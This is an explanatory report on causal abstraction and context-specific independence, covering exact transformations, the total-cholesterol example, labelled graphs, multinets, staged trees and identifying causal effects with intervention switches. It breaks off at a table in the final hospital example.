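# Context-specific independence and causal abstractions that hold only in some contexts

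## What does it mean for one causal model to summarise another?

Causal abstraction is the study of when a simple causal model can stand in for a more detailed one. Engineers describe a litre of gas by its temperature and pressure instead of tracking its roughly 10²² molecules. Similarly, political scientists model blocs of voters, and economists model gross domestic product. A coarse model is useful for causal reasoning only if it correctly predicts what happens when someone acts on the system, for example by heating the gas, airing an advertisement or changing a tax. Its predictions may be right in some circumstances and wrong in others. One possible reason is context-specific independence, in which two variables are independent when a third has one value and dependent when it has another. Causal abstraction matters to people who study neural networks because they want to replace a network's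 internal activity, which is a very large causal system, with a small one that a human can follow.

### Causal models and interventions

In the form used in *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024), a structural causal model has four parts: a set of background variables, whose values come from outside the model; a probability distribution over them; a set of variables that the model explains; and a function for each explained variable that computes its value from some of the other variables. Once the background variables have values, the functions determine all the explained variables, so all the randomness comes from the background variables. The model's causal graph has an arrow from A to B whenever the function for B uses A. If no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point, the graph is a directed acyclic graph.

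Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, offer a small hypothetical example. Blood carries cholesterol in two forms, HDL and LDL. HDL causes one disease and LDL causes another. Both affect heart disease, but HDL tends to prevent it and LDL tends to bring it on:

Disease 1 ← HDL → heart disease ← LDL → Disease 2

HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, independently of each other. That gives four groups.

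| HDL | LDL | Share of people | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | .48 | .4 |
| High | Low | .12 | .1 |
| Low | High | .32 | .8 |
| High | High | .08 | .3 |

We can write the last column as a function by giving each person a background variable U with a random value between 0 and 1. A person has heart disease if U is below the number in their row.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. This differs from observing that X has the value x. Multiplying the probabilities in the table shows that 48.4% of people have heart disease and that about 7% of those patients have high HDL, compared with 20% of the population. Observing the disease therefore gives evidence about HDL. Forcing the disease on people at random, do(heart disease = present), would leave the share with high HDL at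 20%, because the arrow runs from HDL to the disease.

An intervention in a model corresponds to one or more actions in the world. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) give the example of a light bulb, where one can bring about do(bulb = off) by flipping the switch or by removing the bulb. They also attach to each model a list of allowed interventions. If nobody in the room can reach the switch, the list includes only interventions that people can carry out by removing bulbs. Whether one model summarises another can depend on which interventions are allowed.

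### Which independences a graph implies

A Bayesian network keeps the graph and replaces the functions with conditional probabilities, one factor for each variable given its parents (the variables with arrows into it). For the cholesterol graph, the joint probability is

P(HDL) × P(LDL) × P(Disease 1 | HDL) × P(Disease 2 | LDL) × P(heart disease | HDL, LDL).

The network is causal if it also predicts the effects of interventions, where intervening on a variable changes only that variable's factor.

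Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning the first does not change the probability of the second. A test called d-separation finds the independences that follow from the graph alone. It checks every path between two variables, including paths that run against the arrows. A known variable C blocks a path if it is in the middle of a chain (A → C → B) or a fork (A ← C → B). A collider (A → C ← B) blocks the path unless C or something downstream of C is known. If every path is blocked, the two variables are independent given what is known.

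Disease 1 and heart disease, for instance, share a cause, HDL. High HDL causes Disease 1 and tends to prevent heart disease, so people with Disease 1 have heart disease less often than the population as a whole (about 36% against 48.4%). Among people with the same HDL level, the two diseases are independent. HDL and LDL are connected only through a collider, so they are independent in the population as a whole. They are dependent among heart patients, where 57% of those with low HDL have high LDL, compared with 67% of those with high HDL. High HDL protects against heart disease, so patients who have the disease despite high HDL are more likely to have high LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol.

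The test checks only whether the independences implied by the graph hold, not whether there are others. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes calls the further assumption that there are no others Causal Faithfulness. This assumption can fail because the probabilities in a table may happen to have values that produce an extra independence. Context-specific independence also depends on the values of the probabilities, and an ordinary graph does not show it.

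### Two maps and one equation

Suppose now that there are two models of one system, a detailed low-level model and a coarse high-level model. Two maps connect them. The abstraction map τ takes each state of the low-level model to a state of the high-level model: the positions and speeds of all the molecules go to a temperature and a pressure. The intervention map ω takes each allowed low-level intervention to a high-level one. Write P_L[do(i)] for the distribution over low-level states after intervention i, and P_H for its high-level counterpart. Rubenstein and colleagues call the high-level model an exact transformation of the low-level model if, for every allowed i,

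τ(P_L[do(i)]) = P_H[do(ω(i))].

The left side is the distribution we get by intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the outcome. The right side is the distribution we get by summarising the intervention and then carrying it out in the coarse model. The two distributions must be the same.

The definition also requires every high-level intervention to be the image under ω of at least one low-level intervention, so that every intervention in the coarse model can be carried out. Finally, ω must preserve order. If setting further variables, without undoing anything, turns intervention i into intervention j, the same must hold of their images. Otherwise, a second step that only adds to the first in the detailed model could contradict it in the coarse model.

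Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate the equation with an election. The low-level model has 99 voters and two advertisements. The high-level model has a vote total for each of three groups of 33 voters, and a variable for which side won. Voters in the same group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The equation holds if the only allowed interventions are to run or withhold advertisements. If one could also force voter 3 to vote yes, it is unclear what the equation would require, since no intervention on a group total obviously corresponds to that.

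A theorem by Rubenstein and colleagues gives a condition under which averages summarise a linear causal model exactly. The detailed model has n causes and m effects, and the coarse model relates the average cause to the average effect. The coarse model is exact if every cause has the same total influence, a, summed over the effects. Raising the average cause by one unit then raises the average effect by an/m, whichever causes changed. With unequal influences, two interventions could produce the same average cause but different average effects, and no coarse equation could match both.

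Beckers and Halpern think the definition is too permissive, and their counterexample is convincing. It uses two unrelated models, each of which is in one particular state with probability 1 and allows no intervention except doing nothing. If τ maps every state of the first model to the one state that occurs in the second, the second is an exact transformation of the first. A similar map in the other direction makes the first an exact transformation of the second. The equation barely constrains the models when few interventions are allowed or few states have positive probability.

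So they tighten the definition. The equation must hold for every probability distribution over the low-level background variables. The map τ must reach every high-level state, and it now determines ω. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one when τ maps the states compatible with the first exactly onto the states compatible with the second. If every possible high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart in this sense, they call the abstraction strong.

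Their last and strictest notion is constructive abstraction. It divides the low-level variables into one block for each high-level variable, plus a remainder that is ignored. Each high-level variable is a function of its own block only. Xia and Bareinboim illustrate such a map with a study of restaurant meals and body mass. Carbohydrate, fat and protein form one block, and its high-level variable is calories, 4C + 9F + 4P. The dish and the diner's body mass index each have their own block, and the restaurant's name is ignored.

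Some respectable summaries do not fit this pattern. Beckers and Halpern describe a falling object by its mass, speed and height at the low level, and by its kinetic and potential energy at the high level. Both energies depend on the mass, so the blocks would overlap. Changing the mass alone does not fix either energy at a particular value, so the rule for ω matches it with doing nothing, even though both energies change. The energies do form an abstraction, though not a strong one, if the only interventions allowed are those that set all three low-level variables together.

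Constructive abstraction is nonetheless the kind that researchers use most, according to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025). It appeals to anyone who wants to find a concept inside a system, because it ties each high-level variable to a block of low-level variables. An exact transformation alone doesn't specify where in the low-level model a high-level variable sits, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

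### Total cholesterol

Having a block for each concept is not enough for one model to summarise another. Suppose we merge HDL and LDL in the earlier cholesterol table into one variable, total cholesterol, which is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Two diets both produce a medium total, one by raising LDL and the other by raising HDL. The probability of heart disease is .8 after the first diet and .1 after the second.

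No high-level model can reproduce this. Both diets map to do(total = medium), and the right-hand side of the equation gives a single probability of heart disease for that intervention, which would have to equal both .8 and .1. Observational data do not help either. Among people who have a medium total without any intervention, 61% have heart disease, but that figure depends on how common the two mixtures are in the population and is correct for neither diet. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, some past experiments on diet found that raising total cholesterol lowered the risk of heart disease, and others found the opposite. Spirtes and Scheines add that a randomised trial of one particular diet would give a clean result, and nothing in the data would show that reaching the same total another way would have reversed it.

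In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) define the abstract invariance condition. It requires that if two low-level states have the same high-level image, then, for every setting of the background variables, the values that each block takes in response also have the same image. The total in the cholesterol model violates this condition, because anyone whose U lies between .1 and .8 gets heart disease on the first diet but not on the second.

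Only the medium total has an ambiguous effect on heart disease. A low total can arise in only one way, and so can a high one, so do(total = low) and do(total = high) give definite probabilities of heart disease, .4 and .3. Spirtes and Scheines also give a second version of the table, in which the risk is .1 for a low total, .3 for a medium total however it comes about, and .8 for a high one. In that version the total is a good cause of heart disease, but it is still a bad cause of Disease 1, whose probability is .9 with high HDL and .2 with low HDL, whatever the total. A coarse variable can therefore be a good cause of one effect and a bad cause of another within a single model.

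One might try to rescue the total by averaging. Xia and Bareinboim do this for lossy summaries in general, treating a high-level intervention as a random choice among the low-level interventions that fit it. In their example, two insurance companies sell two cheap plans, and claims succeed with probability .9 under one plan and .1 under the other. The first company mostly sells the good cheap plan and the second mostly sells the bad one. Weighting each plan by how often a company sells it gives a "cheap plan" a success rate of .74 at the first company and .26 at the second. The coarse model is now consistent, but it needs an arrow from company to claim that the detailed model does not have, because the effect of a cheap plan now depends on which company sells it.

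Another defence is to deny that the awkward diet was a proper intervention on total cholesterol. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show that if an action counts as the intended intervention only when its result agrees with the model's own definition of that intervention, no experiment can refute any model that fits the observational data. Researchers therefore have to decide which actions count before they look at the results.

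### Human concepts as a coarse model

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, apply this theory to neural networks. The low-level model is the network, with its activations as variables. The high-level model is an algorithm stated in concepts that people understand. The algorithm is a faithful interpretation of the network to the extent that the two agree under intervention. Networks suit this work unusually well because researchers can measure and set every internal variable exactly, which nobody can do with an economy or a brain.

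A person's concepts may then be a coarse model of something that an AI represents more finely, and any one of them may behave like total cholesterol. Suppose an engineer speaks of a network's "confidence", but the network has two internal variables, one for how familiar a question is and one for how well a draft answer survives checking. "Confidence" works as a cause on questions where the two variables have the same effect on the output. Where their effects are opposite, raising confidence through one variable pushes the output in the opposite direction from raising it through the other, so an instruction to raise confidence has no definite meaning. This leaves open whether the concept is wrong or is right only for some questions.

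Making "right for some questions only" precise requires the word "context", which has two uses in this literature. For Beckers and Halpern, a context is a setting of all the background variables. In work on context-specific independence, a context is an assignment of values to some of the variables, such as C = 0, and those may be variables that the model explains. This report uses the second meaning from here on. A concept that holds in one context may have no counterpart in another. Geiger and colleagues allow for this by letting τ and ω be partial maps, undefined for some states and some interventions.

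## How can a causal graph change with the value of a variable?

A variable's parents in a causal graph can depend on the value of another variable. Poole and Zhang (2003), in *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference*, give the example of a house with central air conditioning, where the indoor temperature depends on the weather when the system is off, but on the thermostat when it is on. An ordinary graph needs arrows to the indoor temperature from the weather, the thermostat and the on/off switch, because each matters some of the time. This graph doesn't show that the weather and the thermostat never matter at the same time.

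Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen (2019), in *Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations*, describe an antibiotic that normally kills more bacteria at higher doses. When a mutation makes the bacteria resistant, the number of bacteria is independent of the dose. Poole and Zhang describe a bank that asks loan applicants whether they own or rent their home, and asks only the owners what it is worth. Among renters, the bank's decision is independent of the value of the home.

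### Independence in a single context

The standard definition comes from Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (1996), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*. Take four sets of variables X, Y, Z and C that do not overlap, and let c be one assignment of values to C. X and Y are independent given Z in the context c if

P(X | Z, c, Y) = P(X | Z, c) whenever P(Y, Z, c) > 0.

Context-specific independence (CSI) means that once we know Z and that C has the value c, learning Y does not change the probability of X. Ordinary conditional independence requires this for every value of C. CSI requires it only for c, so X and Y may be dependent at other values of C.

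The difference affects how many probabilities a model needs. Three yes/no variables with no independences need seven: one for the first variable, two for the second given the first, and four for the third given the other two. If the second and third are independent given the first, the third variable needs only two and the total is five, as Pensar (2016) works out in *Structure Learning of Context-Specific Graphical Models*. If they are independent only when the first variable is 0, the third variable needs one probability in that context and two in the other, so the total is six.

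The condition P(Y, Z, c) > 0 excludes combinations of values that never occur. If Y has only one possible value in the context c, X and Y are trivially independent in that context, whatever mechanism connects them.

Boutilier and colleagues illustrate the definition with a variable X that has three parents, U, V and W, each of them true or false. A full table has eight rows, one for each combination of the parents' values. In their example the four rows where U is true all contain the same probability, so five rows are enough:

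| U | V | W | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | Either | p₁ |
| False | True | True | p₂ |
| False | True | False | p₃ |
| False | False | True | p₄ |
| False | False | False | p₅ |

A variable X can be independent of V and W when U is true, but depend on them when U is false. Regularities like this were already common in 1996, when two commercial programs for building Bayesian networks, one of them Microsoft's, had special features for entering them.

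An independence between a variable and one of its parents is called local, and we can check it directly in the table. To find out whether V matters when U is true, we compare rows where U is true and W has the same value but V differs. If the probability of X is the same in each such pair, V does not matter in that context.

### Deleting vacuous edges

Many interesting independences are not local, because they concern variables that are several arrows apart. To find these, Boutilier and colleagues first simplify the graph. They call the edge from Y into X vacuous in a context c if X passes the local check for Y when any parents of X in C are held at their values in c. They delete every edge that is vacuous in c, then apply d-separation to the remaining graph, treating the variables in C as known. If this shows that X and Y are independent given Z, then X and Y are CSI-separated given Z in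 c.

We can try this on the house. Suppose that people tend to switch on the air conditioning in hot weather, and that a bar of chocolate melts if the kitchen gets too warm:

weather → air conditioning → indoor temperature → chocolate

weather → indoor temperature ← thermostat

When the air conditioning is on, the chocolate is independent of the weather. We can't read this from a single table, because the chocolate's only parent is the indoor temperature, so we check the arrows in the graph. In the table for the indoor temperature, rows with the air conditioning on that differ only in the weather have the same entries. The arrow from the weather to the indoor temperature is therefore vacuous in this context, and we delete it. The arrow from the thermostat stays. The only remaining path from the weather to the chocolate runs through the air conditioning, which blocks the path because it is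 in the middle of a chain and we know its value.

When the air conditioning is off, we delete the arrow from the thermostat instead. The direct arrow from the weather to the indoor temperature stays, and the weather does carry information about the chocolate.

The local check can miss arrows that have no influence in a context, because it uses only context variables that are parents of X. Suppose a lamp on the wall is lit exactly when the air conditioning is on. The lamp is not a parent of the indoor temperature, so in the context "lamp lit" the check keeps the arrow from the weather, even though the weather has no influence in that context. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (2026) covers such cases with a broader definition. A set of parents is inactive in a context if, once the other parents are known, it makes no difference to X across the combinations of parent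 values that can occur in that context. This definition allows the context variables to be anywhere in the graph.

With this broader definition we can no longer judge arrows one at a time. Suppose that in some context three parents are always all 0 or all 1. Knowing one of them then tells us the other two, so any one parent is inactive, and so is any pair. But if the child depends on their shared value, deleting all three arrows would be a mistake.

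### What the procedure misses

Boutilier and colleagues prove that CSI-separation is sound, meaning that every independence it finds holds in every probability distribution that agrees with the graph and the local independences. They also state, as a completeness theorem, that for any graph and any list of local independences, some distribution agrees with both and has no independences except those CSI-separation finds. If this theorem is correct, no other method that works only from the graph and the list could safely find more independences.

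As worded, the completeness theorem is too strong. Consider a circuit in which a signal passes from A to M only when a switch S is up, and from M to B only when S is down:

A → M → B, with S → M and S → B

If we leave S open, neither arrow in the chain is vacuous. The path from A to B is clear and CSI-separation finds no independence. But no signal can ever get from A to B. When S is up, the arrow from M to B is vacuous, and when S is down, the arrow from A to M is. A and B are therefore independent whichever value S has. A is also independent of S, so

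P(B | A) = Σₛ P(B | s) P(s) = P(B).

A and B are independent in every distribution that fits this graph and its two local independences, which the theorem rules out. Pensar, Nyman and colleagues (2013) give examples of the same kind in *Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs*. They credit a textbook by Koller and Friedman for the observation that one may have to reason by cases, running the procedure once for each value of S and combining the answers.

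Tikka and colleagues report that in practice CSI-separation misses many important independences, so their search program includes a rule for combining cases. That rule is all we need for the circuit: if A and B are independent given S, and at least one of them is independent of S, then A and B are independent when S is unknown.

### Tables in the form of trees

Boutilier and colleagues store a table with repeated entries as a decision tree. Each branching point splits on one parent, and each leaf holds a probability distribution for X. In the table above, the tree splits first on U. The "true" branch ends in p₁, while the "false" branch splits on V and W, which gives five leaves in total. A parent's edge to X is vacuous in a context if the parent appears on none of the branches consistent with that context. Checking this is fast because it takes a single pass through the tree.

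It can miss an independence, though, because a tree has to split on its parents in some order. Here is a tree from Boutilier and colleagues with four parents, A, B, C and D, which splits on A first:

| A | B | C | D | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | – | – | True | p₁ |
| True | – | – | False | p₂ |
| False | True | – | – | p₃ |
| False | False | True | – | p₄ |
| False | False | False | True | p₅ |
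| False | False | False | False | p₆ |

Suppose that p₁ equals p₅ and p₂ equals p₆. Then A makes no difference when B and C are both false, because D determines the probability in the same way whether A is true or false. But every branch begins with A, so the check still counts A as relevant. Boutilier and colleagues prove that no check based only on the tree's shape can do better, because if a parent appears on a branch consistent with the context, some choice of numbers at the leaves would make that parent matter. To find the extra independence, we have to compare the numbers.

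We can also turn the context-specific structure into an ordinary graph by adding variables. Suppose X depends on B₁ and B₂ when A is true, and on B₃ and B₄ when A is false. We add one variable for the value X would have if A were true and another for the value it would have if A were false, and let A select between them. With yes/no variables, the original table has 32 entries, while the new version needs two tables with four entries each and a fixed selector with eight rows. In the air-conditioned house, one potential indoor temperature depends on the weather, the other depends on the thermostat, and the on/off switch selects one of them. The smaller tables speed up computation, but the new graph has the same arrows in every context, so we still have to look inside the selector to see which parents matter when.

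### The guard's story in three notations

Geiger and Heckerman had approached the problem through the graph five years earlier. Their example in *Advances in Probabilistic Reasoning* (1991) is a guard at the entrance to a secured building who expects workers, visitors and spies. The guard can see a person's gender and whether the person wears a badge. Spies are mostly men and always wear badges to fool the guard. Visitors have no badges. Among workers, women wear badges more often than men.

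A single Bayesian network for this story has arrows from the kind of person to gender and badge, and from gender to badge. It needs two numbers for the three kinds of person, three for gender and six for badge-wearing, or 11 in total. The arrow from gender to badge is there only because of the workers. The graph doesn't show that gender is irrelevant to badge-wearing for spies and visitors.

Geiger and Heckerman replace the single network with two. The network for spies and visitors has arrows from the kind of person to gender and to badge, and none between gender and badge. The network for workers has an arrow from gender to badge. Describing badge-wearing now takes one number for spies, one for visitors and two for workers, so the total falls from 11 to 9.

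Such a set of networks is a Bayesian multinet. To build one, we choose a distinguished variable h, here the kind of person, and divide its values into blocks A₁, …, Aₖ so that each value is in exactly one block. For each block we draw a Bayesian network of P(u₁, …, uₙ | Aᵢ), the distribution of all the variables given that h has a value in that block. The blocks in the guard's story are {spy, visitor} and {worker}.

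The independence in this example is trivial in the sense mentioned earlier. All spies wear badges and no visitors do, so badge-wearing doesn't vary within either group and there is nothing for gender to explain. But the two networks would not change if 90% of male spies and 90% of female spies wore badges instead.

A multinet can also show that two values of the distinguished variable have the same effect on some variables. In a second version of the story, executives arrive too. Only they come in limousines, but they wear badges exactly as the workers do. Within the block {worker, executive}, gender and badge-wearing don't help to tell the two apart, so that network has an arrow from the kind of person to limousines but none to gender or badge-wearing. Geiger and Heckerman call this lack of dependence subset independence, and it can save a great deal of work. In lymph-node pathology, for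 example, there are more than 60 diseases, but fewer than 20% of the possible findings help to distinguish any given pair.

The notation can only represent contexts that come from one distinguished variable. Every network must include all the variables, even those that don't help to tell its own hypotheses apart. The related similarity networks reduce this burden. A multinet works best when the distinguished variable has no parents, because knowing an effect can make its causes dependent.

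Pensar and colleagues return to a single graph. They take the network that needs 11 numbers and label the arrow from gender to badge {spy, visitor}. The label means that badge does not depend on gender for spies and visitors, so the model needs 9 numbers, as the multinet does.

### Labelled graphs

In a labelled graph (LDAG), the label on an arrow from Xᵢ to Xⱼ is the set of contexts in which Xⱼ is independent of Xᵢ. Each context is an assignment x_L of values to L, the set of Xⱼ's other parents, so an arrow can have a label only if its target has at least two parents. In the guard's story, badge has the parents gender and kind of person, so the label on the arrow from gender to badge is a set of kinds of person.

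To obtain the graph for a given context, we delete every arrow whose label the context satisfies. A context satisfies a label if it fixes at least one of the variables in L and every assignment to L consistent with the context is in the label. CSI-separation then applies to the resulting graph as before.

Pensar and colleagues give an abstract example of what labels add to trees. We can picture it as a lamp X with two switches, V and W, and a mode K. When K = 0, the probability that the lamp is lit is different for each of the four settings of the switches. When K = 1, the probability is p if both switches are on and q otherwise. In that mode, X is therefore independent of W when V is off, and independent of V when W is off.

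A tree cannot show both independences. Suppose it splits on K and then on V. When K = 1 and V is off, the branch ends in a leaf with q. When K = 1 and V is on, the tree has to split on W, which gives a second leaf with q and one with p. The tree then has seven leaves for only six different probabilities, a duplication known as the replication problem. V also appears on every branch with K = 1, so we cannot see that V is irrelevant when W is off. If the tree splits on W before V, we cannot see that W is irrelevant when V is off.

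Labels have no order, so the labelled graph shows both independences. The arrow from W to the lamp gets the label (K = 1, V = off), and the arrow from V gets (K = 1, W = off). The context K = 1 alone satisfies neither label, because each switch still matters if the other is on. The context K = 1, V = off satisfies the label on the arrow from W, so we delete that arrow in that context.

Decision graphs, which are trees whose branches can rejoin, also avoid the duplication, because they can merge the two leaves with q. But they can also merge any other leaves, including groups that do not correspond to any context-specific independence. Pensar and colleagues see labels as a compromise, because labels can express more than trees and make the independences easier to read than decision graphs do.

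Different sets of labels can mean the same thing, because some labels follow from others. Suppose that, with K = 1, W were irrelevant whether V was on or off, and V were irrelevant when W was off. All four probabilities would then be equal, so V would also be irrelevant when W was on. Pensar and colleagues call a labelled graph maximal if its labels include every label that follows from the others. Two maximal graphs with the same arrows represent the same independences only if their labels are identical. If a label in a maximal graph covers every possible assignment, the arrow has no effect and we can drop it. A maximal graph without such arrows is regular, and every labelled graph has a regular maximal equivalent.

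Pensar and colleagues also suggest that the share of possible assignments in a label indicates how weak the arrow's influence is. I would treat this only as a rough guide. The label {spy, visitor} covers two of the three kinds of person, but if nearly everyone who approaches the building is a worker, the arrow is active nearly all the time.

*On the Granularity of Causal Effect Identifiability* (2025) offers an alternative to deleting the arrows with satisfied labels. It defines context-induced graphs, which preserve the independences that hold in the context. It must also be possible to fill in the tables of such a graph by copying entries from the original model so that every state compatible with the context keeps its original probability. The graphs of Pensar and colleagues do not always meet this second requirement, but they are unique, whereas one context can have several context-induced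 graphs.

### Staged trees and CStrees

To build a staged tree, we put the variables in an order, here kind of person, gender and badge, and draw a tree of everything that can happen. Each branching point stands for a history, such as "spy, male", and histories after which the next variable has the same probabilities form a stage. For badge-wearing, the two spy histories form one stage, the two visitor histories form another, and the two worker histories have a stage each, so this model also needs 9 numbers. Stages can group histories freely, so a male worker and a male executive can share a stage, as can the three settings in which the lamp has probability q. However, the trees grow quickly, with 20 yes/no variables producing more than a million complete histories, and it is hard to see from them what causes what. Duarte and Solus (2021), in *Representation of Context-Specific Causal Models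 with Observational and Interventional Data*, therefore define a narrower class, CStrees, in which each stage must consist of all the histories that agree with one particular context. We can redraw a CStree as a collection of ordinary graphs, each for a particular context. A CStree can represent the original story of the guard, but it cannot put the lamp's three settings in one stage, because no single context includes those three and excludes the fourth. In their tests on simulated and real data, CStrees predicted about as accurately as general staged trees.

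### What each notation shows and what it costs to check

| Notation | Contexts it can show | What a reader cannot see in it | Numbers for the guard's story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | None | Any independence that holds only in some contexts | 11 |
| Tree-structured table | Those that fit the tree's order of splits | One of the lamp's two independences | 9 |
| Bayesian multinet | Values, or blocks of values, of one distinguished variable | Contexts that combine several variables | 9 |
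| Labelled graph | Any assignment to the other parents of an arrow's target | That two values of one parent, such as worker and executive, have the same effect | 9 |
| CStree | Any assignment to earlier variables, if the stages do not overlap | One of the lamp's two independences; that worker and executive have the same effect | 9 |
| Staged tree | Any grouping of histories | Which variables cause which, except with effort | 9 |

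Labelled graphs seem to me the most useful of these for tying concepts to variables, because they keep all the variables in one picture and each label gives the exact conditions under which an arrow can be removed. Their main limitation is that they can't show subset independence, which a multinet or a staged tree can.

Each label is easy to read, but working out what the labels imply together can be very hard. In an ordinary graph, an algorithm can check any conditional independence in time proportional to the size of the graph, as *First-Order Context-Specific Likelihood Weighting in Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2022) notes. For labelled graphs, Corander, Hyttinen and colleagues (2019) prove in *A logical approach to context-specific independence* that deciding whether the arrows and labels imply a given independence is coNP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for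 every graph unless P = NP.

The difficulty appears when we extend the circuit with the switch S, where a signal could get from A to B only if S were up and down at once. We replace S with many yes/no variables and lengthen the chain so that it has one arrow for each clause of a logical formula. A clause is a condition such as "R is true, or S is false, or T is true". Each arrow's label lists the values that violate its clause, and those values break the chain at that arrow. The chain is therefore intact exactly when an assignment satisfies every clause, and its two ends are independent given all the yes/no variables exactly when no such assignment exists. Finding out whether one exists is 3-SAT, a standard example of a problem with no known fast method.

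Reasoning about many contexts at once is hard. In any one context, we can delete the vacuous edges and run d-separation quickly, but 30 yes/no variables have more than a billion joint assignments. Tikka and colleagues keep the computation manageable by trying the faster checks first. Their program looks for the independence in the labels, then tries CSI-separation, and reasons by cases only if both fail. Contexts that leave the same edges in place share one graph, so the program checks only one context from each group. It may miss an independence that the graph implies, but any independence it finds is genuine.

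## Do these independences say anything about interventions?

Context-specific independence is a fact about probabilities. In the air-conditioned house, the weather and the indoor temperature could show the same pattern of independence even if the indoor temperature affected the weather. An abstraction has to predict what happens when someone acts on a system, so it must also specify which variable causes which. Duarte and Solus point out that different collections of context graphs can imply the same independences, and that data from interventions can help tell them apart. Labels on a causal graph give more information than the independences alone, because each label belongs to an arrow with a known direction.

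### An intervention is a context

Tikka and colleagues translate claims about interventions into claims about contexts. They give each variable X an extra parent, the intervention node I_X, which works like a switch. When I_X = 0, X gets its value from its usual causes. When I_X = 1, those causes have no influence on X and the experimenter chooses its value. In a labelled graph, this takes a new arrow from I_X to X and an addition to the label on every other arrow into X: the arrow is vacuous whenever I_X = 1, whatever values X's other parents have. An intervention is then a context like any other:

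P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y | X = x, I_X = 1).

We represent do(X = x) in an ordinary causal graph by deleting all the edges into X. If the graph includes a switch for the intervention, those edges are vacuous when the switch is on, so deleting them is a case of deleting vacuous edges. For example, in the context where we force the indoor temperature to 20 degrees, the weather, the thermostat and the air conditioning no longer affect it, but it still affects the chocolate.

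The causal content comes from the assumption that I_X has an arrow only to X. Turning the switch changes only the mechanism that sets X's value. A drug trial violates this assumption if patients recover faster merely because they know doctors are watching them.

Switches like these are older than labelled graphs. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) traces them to work by Judea Pearl in 1993. The paper treats them as decisions with no probabilities of their own, because how often people intervene is not a property of the system. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) argues that a proof may still treat switches as random variables, as long as neither its assumptions nor its conclusions are about the switches' distribution.

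### An effect that do-calculus misses

A causal effect is identifiable if the causal graph and the distribution of the observed variables determine it, so no experiment is needed. Hidden common causes can make an effect unidentifiable. Hyttinen and Viinikka (2020), in *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Effects*, compare two models with a hidden variable L, which is a fair coin. In one model, X is a second coin and Y copies X. In the other, X and Y both copy L. Both models give the same distribution of X and Y, which are always equal and take each value half the time. But under do(X = 1), Y is always 1 in the first model and is 1 only half the time in the second. The problem remains if Y copies correctly only 90% of the time.

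Pearl's do-calculus, published in 1995, is a set of three rules for turning expressions that contain do into expressions that don't. In terms of switches, they are:

1. We can add or drop an observation if it is independent of Y, given everything else we know and the interventions already made.
2. We can replace do(Z) by observing Z if, once we know the value of Z, the switch I_Z is independent of Y.
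3. We can drop do(Z) altogether if I_Z is independent of Y even when we don't know the value of Z.

These rules are complete for the standard problem, meaning that they find a formula whenever the graph and the observed distribution determine the effect. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) formally defines completeness and confirms this result. It also shows that the rules are incomplete when the data consist of several distributions, each covering only some of the variables. Even in the standard problem, completeness concerns only what follows from an unlabelled graph, and labels can make more effects identifiable.

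The main example of Tikka and colleagues has three observed variables, A, X and Y, and a hidden variable L:

- A → X and A → Y
- L → Y
- L → X, vacuous when A = 0
- X → Y, vacuous when A = 1

For example, suppose A is the hospital a patient attends, X is whether the patient gets an antibiotic, Y is whether the patient recovers within a week, and L is whether the patient is robust or frail, which the records omit. Hospital 0 assigns the drug by lottery, so L does not affect X there. At hospital 1, doctors choose who gets the drug and favor robust patients, but all the infections there are resistant, so the drug has no effect.

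Each label rules out one of the two coin models. At hospital 0, X cannot copy L, so any association between the drug and recovery comes from the drug. At hospital 1, Y cannot copy X, so any association comes from L.

Do-calculus cannot use either fact. If we could consider hospital 0 alone, its second rule would apply, because once we know whether a patient got the drug, it doesn't matter whether someone forced the choice. If we could consider hospital 1 alone, its third rule would apply, because forcing the choice makes no difference to recovery. But we have to check the rules in the plain graph, and neither rule applies there because that graph keeps all the arrows for both hospitals.

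### The derivation, with numbers

We can split the effect by hospital:

P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | do(X), A = 0) P(A = 0) + P(Y | do(X), A = 1) P(A = 1).

The weights are the ordinary shares of patients, because giving someone a drug does not move them to another hospital.

In the context A = 0, we delete the arrow from L to X. The switch I_X now connects to Y only through X and through A, and we know the values of both. Y is therefore independent of the switch, and P(Y | do(X), A = 0) = P(Y | A = 0, X).

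The context A = 1 takes two steps, and their order matters. We begin with P(Y | X, A = 1, I_X = 1). The switch makes the arrow from L to X vacuous, and A = 1 makes the arrow from X to Y vacuous. X is then independent of Y, and we can drop it, which leaves P(Y | A = 1, I_X = 1). Now we can drop the switch as well, because its only remaining route to Y through L runs into a collider at X, and X is no longer among the things we know. If we had tried to drop the switch first, with X still known, that path would have been open. The result is P(Y | A = 1), and the whole formula is

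P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | A = 0, X) P(A = 0) + P(Y | A = 1) P(A = 1).

Suppose that 60% of patients attend hospital 0, where 80% of those who get the drug recover. At hospital 1, 30% of all patients recover. These numbers are invented too. If every patient got the drug, the recovery rate would be

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60.

A more familiar method is the back-door formula, which compares treated and untreated patients within each hospital and then averages over hospitals. It uses P(Y | A = 1, X) where the correct formula has P(Y | A = 1). To see why this matters, we can fill in the hidden variable at hospital 1:

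| Patients at hospital 1 | Share | Get the drug | Recover, with or without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Frail | 60% | 10% | 10% |

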